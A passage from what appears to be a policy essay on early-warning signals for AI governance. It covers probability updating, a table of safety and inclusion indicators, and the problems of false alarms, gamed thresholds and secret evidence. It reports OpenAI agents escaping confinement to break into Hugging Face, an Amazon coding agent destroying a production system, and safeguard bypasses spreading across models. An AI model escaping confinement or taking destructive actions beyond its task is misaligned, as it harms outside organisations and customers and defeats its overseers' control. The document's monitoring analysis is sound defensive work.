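| One general warning and one good sign | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

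All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often any signal would appear in each scenario, and changing the guesses changes the answer. If the first observation had a probability of 0.5 in the mixed cases instead of 0.3, it would raise the probability of the worst case only to 35%.

The arithmetic still helps analysts choose what to watch. A new statement of AI principles may be very likely in all four scenarios, in which case it doesn't help distinguish them. One warning about safety and one about inclusion are stronger evidence of the worst case than two warnings about safety. The absence of a signal is also evidence if monitoring works. If the first observation could have appeared but did not, the probability of the worst case falls from 25% to 15%.

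Watching for improvement matters for the same reason. In the table, a good sign cancels much of an earlier warning and makes the mixed scenarios the most likely. Haasnoot and colleagues also look for "opportunity tipping points", when conditions improve enough to allow a measure that was previously too expensive or difficult. A government that watches only for danger might not notice when its rivals become willing to accept inspections.

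### What should happen at the threshold

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, favours automatic responses to particular capabilities or patterns of incidents. If these appear, public bodies would tighten access, add human oversight, order an independent review or suspend the system. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power in the age of AI, also argues that monitoring is not enough without conditions that trigger intervention, such as a limit on market concentration.

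RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) is more cautious and advises against treating indicators as trip wires. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on the circumstances. They do want triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research.

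Governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed those exams, so the weak response to past milestones is poor evidence against trip wires. False alarms are a better objection. If nine independent signals each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is a 61% chance of at least one. Requiring three signals in the same year before acting reduces the chance of a false alarm to 5%, but it also delays action when the danger is real.

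*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a compromise: a warning system for developers' internal use of AI, modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Bank regulators watch how fast credit is growing relative to the economy. When it grows unusually fast, they have to say publicly whether banks need more capital, but they make the final decision themselves. Mehta wants a similar index for surges in AI capability. It would oblige officials to explain themselves without forcing a particular response, which seems a sensible default for signals that nobody has yet tested.

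The speed of monitoring and review also matters. Mehta would measure changes over weeks or a few quarters, and Xavier recommends reviewing AI controls every three or six months. By comparison, the Delta Programme's plans are due for revision every six years.

Officials may resist even this much commitment. Hermans and colleagues interviewed six people with a stake in the water supply from the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake. Several of the thresholds they collected used words such as "frequently" or "often" instead of numbers. Reliable thresholds were technically difficult to set because they required specialist studies, and politically difficult because an exact figure for acceptable shortages would commit officials to a position. A nature organisation said instead that "if you notice a decline, you are already too late".

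AI thresholds also raise both technical and political questions. Engineers can help decide what test result shows that a model is dangerous. The political question is how many countries may go without useful AI before inclusion has failed, and the people who live in those countries have the strongest claim to help answer it.

### Twelve candidate signals

Published lists of indicators rarely cover both safety and inclusion. *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (2025) is an exception, recommending that ownership concentration, audit transparency and participation rates be tracked. It is about cities, so its indicators need adapting before they can be applied to relations between countries.

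In the table below, the first five signals mainly concern safety and the next four mainly concern inclusion. The last three would show movement away from the worst case. "New" marks a signal proposed here rather than taken from a published list. The thresholds are also new, except in the two rows that credit a source for them. All the lead times are rough guesses at how long governments would have before the harm became hard to reverse or, for the last three signals, how long the benefits would take to appear.

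| Signal | Data source | Direction | Threshold | Lead time | Likeliest false alarm | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents without an outside investigation | Company disclosures, court records | Worse if their share rises | More than half of known serious incidents in a year | 1–2 years | Investigators are at work but have not published | New |
| Agreements for governments to test models before release | Developers and testing agencies | Worse if they lapse | Two leading developers without one for six months | 6–12 months | A legal duty to test has replaced them | New |
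| Expert testing hours, adjusted for independence and access | Developers' safety reports | Worse if they fall | Half the hours of the previous model | Weeks to months | Better tools let testers work faster | Signal: Mehta |
| One way of bypassing safeguards works on several developers' models | Confidential reports to a public body | Worse if it spreads | Two developers in one reporting period | Days to weeks | The trick unlocks nothing dangerous | Signal and threshold: Mehta |
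| Share of AI research that AI carries out | Developers' internal records | Worse if it rises faster than oversight | More than 50% | Months | AI does many small tasks while people direct the work | Signal and threshold: Sarma and colleagues |
| Share of AI compute that five companies own | Epoch AI's estimates | Worse if it rises | 75% | 2–4 years | Owners rent more of it out on fair terms | Adapted from *The Digital Gorilla* |
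| Withdrawal of models from poorer markets | Lists of supported countries, prices | Worse if it spreads | Two major suppliers each leave ten or more poorer countries | 3–12 months | A short legal dispute or a delayed launch | New |
| AI use in the Global North divided by use in the South | Microsoft's estimates | Worse if it rises | 2.0 | 1–2 years | Microsoft changes its method | New |
| States leaving shared AI forums | Membership and attendance records | Worse if more leave | Ten states in a year, or the United States or China | 1–3 years | They have moved to a more effective forum | New |
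| Full access for outside investigators after a serious incident | Investigators' reports | Better if it spreads | Two developers in a year | About 1 year | Companies open up only their easiest cases | New |
| Institutes in poorer countries that test frontier models | The institutes' reports | Better if their number rises | Three institutes | 1–2 years | Testers see no more than ordinary customers do | New |
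| Money paid out for AI capacity in poorer countries | Audited accounts of funds | Better if it rises | $1 billion a year | 2–5 years | Donors relabel existing aid | New |

A serious incident here is one in which an AI system injured someone, damaged an outside organisation or escaped its developer's control. Without such a definition, a company could avoid triggering the first signal by calling every incident minor.

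Some of these signals are weaker evidence than they look. The concentration of compute may reduce inclusion but make a race safer, since fewer developers could compete. It is therefore hard to tell from this signal whether the world is heading for the worst case or for safety at the expense of inclusion. The table leaves out the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones because a longer delay could similarly reduce both access and misuse.

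As of December 2026, one warning sign is close to its threshold and another depends on a disputed count. Five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and at that pace they would reach the 75% threshold around the end of 2026. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and outside researchers have published a detailed investigation of one episode. Whether the first signal has appeared depends on how many of the others were serious. The North's rate of AI use is 1.78 times the South's, below the threshold of 2.0. Five leading American developers still have testing agreements with the US government, and new forums have opened to more countries. There is no shared measure of how much AI research is automated, and no comparable data over time on testing hours. None of the good signs has clearly appeared. The investigators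 of the July break-in had only partial access, and the UN's Global Fund on AI is still a proposal.

### When one cause sets off several alarms

In the earlier example, the probability of the worst case rises from 46% to 65% only if the two observations are independent. If the second merely repeats the first half the time and is otherwise independent, the probability rises to 52%. If it always repeats the first, the probability stays at 46%.

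AI signals are likely to worsen together because so much depends on the same few companies. One of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues warned that reliance on a few large cloud providers could let a governance breakdown spread through several AI ecosystems at once. If one of these providers left twenty poorer countries, a supplier that depended on it might have to leave too, and the gap in AI use could widen. Two entries in the table would then get worse because of one business decision, so they would not be independent evidence of drift.

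News reports can create the same illusion. If five newspapers repeat a leaked document, an automated monitor may record five signals when there is only one source. Analysts can reduce the problem by grouping signals that share a cause or a source and counting each group once. But grouping can also lead them to underrate a common cause, which may be what makes safety and inclusion fail together. An analyst should count the provider's departure as one piece of evidence and still take its effects on both safety and inclusion seriously.

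### When no data looks like good news

The OECD admits that its news-based incident monitor is probably incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. In 2025 it planned to add court rulings, decisions by oversight bodies and reports that anyone could submit. These sources would help, but they may help most in countries where the data are already good, because many countries with few technology reporters also have few specialised courts or regulators.

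Xavier notes that the OECD's index of national AI policies lacks comparable data. The figures on access also have gaps. Microsoft's latest estimates of AI use cover 147 economies, so at least 46 of the UN's 193 member states are missing.

A low number of reported AI incidents can reflect missing data rather than safety. Suppose a faulty medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in two countries. In the first, a hospital investigates and a newspaper publishes the results. In the second, nobody keeps records. A map of incidents would show a problem only in the first country, although its patients now have some protection and patients in the second have none. Organizations that track incidents should therefore show "no data" separately from "no incidents" and publish what share of the world's population their sources cover.

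Better coverage costs money. Hermans and colleagues point out that everyone can learn from good monitoring but particular organisations have to pay for it, and that planners easily underestimate the expense for local bodies. A poor country's health service has little reason to report AI errors to a database in Paris if it gets nothing in return. It might report them in exchange for help investigating them, or for early warnings from other countries.

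### When people manage the number

A threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval to replace equipment above a certain price. Its engineers ordered the parts separately, so that each order cost too little to need approval. Repairs became quicker but more expensive, and the records no longer showed what the engineers were doing.

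AI developers have similar opportunities. Mehta would count the hours that experts spend testing a model and give less weight to testers who lack independence or access. Among equally independent testers, an hour of testing through the ordinary public service would count one-fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. Mehta calls these weights placeholders and wants to discount repeated work, since a company could otherwise get a high score by paying people to try the same attacks again.

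Another of Mehta's measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do across the sector. It multiplies the model's training compute by scores for autonomy and reach, each between 0 and 1. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach score of 0.5 scores 40. If its developer confines it and its reach score falls to 0.01, the result drops to 0.8.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows the danger of relying on that calculation. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access, so an honest assessor might have rated their reach as almost zero shortly before they attacked another company. Mehta proposes a small minimum for the reach of very capable models, but that would still have produced a low score. Because confinement can fail, it needs its own signpost.

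AI developers may choose favourable assumptions when they assess their own risks. Regulators found that banks did this when they used their own models to calculate how risky their assets were. Newer rules limit the problem by requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's own gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests that AI developers publish their own risk scores beside standard ones, so that outsiders can see the difference.

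Mehta also argues that regulators should let thresholds change, because a company can time its releases around a fixed number. But the main reason for fixing thresholds in advance is to stop officials from moving them when the news is bad. Regulators can satisfy both aims by fixing the rule for changing a threshold instead of the number itself. For example, a law could require an independent body to reset a capability test every six months and forbid changes during an investigation.

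AI tests also become less useful over time, even when nobody cheats. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release. They recommend using several imperfect measures together, including private tests that developers have not seen. A company might improve its result on one published measure without making its models safer, but it would find it harder to do this on all of them.

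### When the evidence is secret

Secrecy can hide warnings and also make bad scenarios look good. The observation discussed earlier had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. If companies in the worst case conceal three quarters of these events, while the public learns of all of them in the other scenarios, the chance of a public report in the worst case falls from 0.6 to 0.15. A report would then lower the probability of the worst case from 25% to 18%, and silence would raise it to 27%. A disclosure can therefore be a better sign about governance than a clean record, even when the event it reveals is alarming.

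Mehta considers internal AI systems among the least regulated, although they are often more capable than public ones. Developers are the first to know how much research their models do and how often their agents break rules, but they may have reasons not to share this, such as competition, legal risk and the security of their systems.

One way to depend less on developers is open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can lawfully obtain. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control in this way. It draws on research from several fields and interviews with 14 specialists in areas such as AI safety, cybersecurity and human rights investigations. It concludes that such detection is partly feasible and worth building now, but it rates only two of the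 12 kinds of evidence it assesses highly for both feasibility and value.

Bollinger and colleagues see open sources as a supplement to other monitoring. Public information can reveal that something deserves investigation, but it cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold much of the most telling data. They had not tested their methods on a real case, and said that none had been confirmed as of June 2026. The methods could now be tested on that summer's incidents. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did, which is encouraging for outside detection, but it had the advantage of watching its own systems.

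Loss of control may also look ordinary. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was asked to make a routine repair in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the system customers were using, causing a 13-hour outage. This could easily appear in an incident database as a technical fault. Bollinger and colleagues also found that people check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful, so monitors need to watch the supervisors as well as the AI.

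Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the AI industry the most valuable reform. A monitor that depends on developers for money may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses them. Independent funding would not give monitors access to company records, so Bollinger and colleagues also recommend formal agreements to share data.

A government agency could demand the data instead, but Mehta warns that it might use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour. Mehta's safeguards include collecting as little data as possible, punishing its use for purposes other than safety, and ending the agency's powers unless the legislature renews them. These rules would protect developers and perhaps the agency's own citizens, but governments elsewhere would still need a right to see the warnings. Without that right, a monitor in Washington could detect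 a danger to Malawi and not tell Malawi's government.
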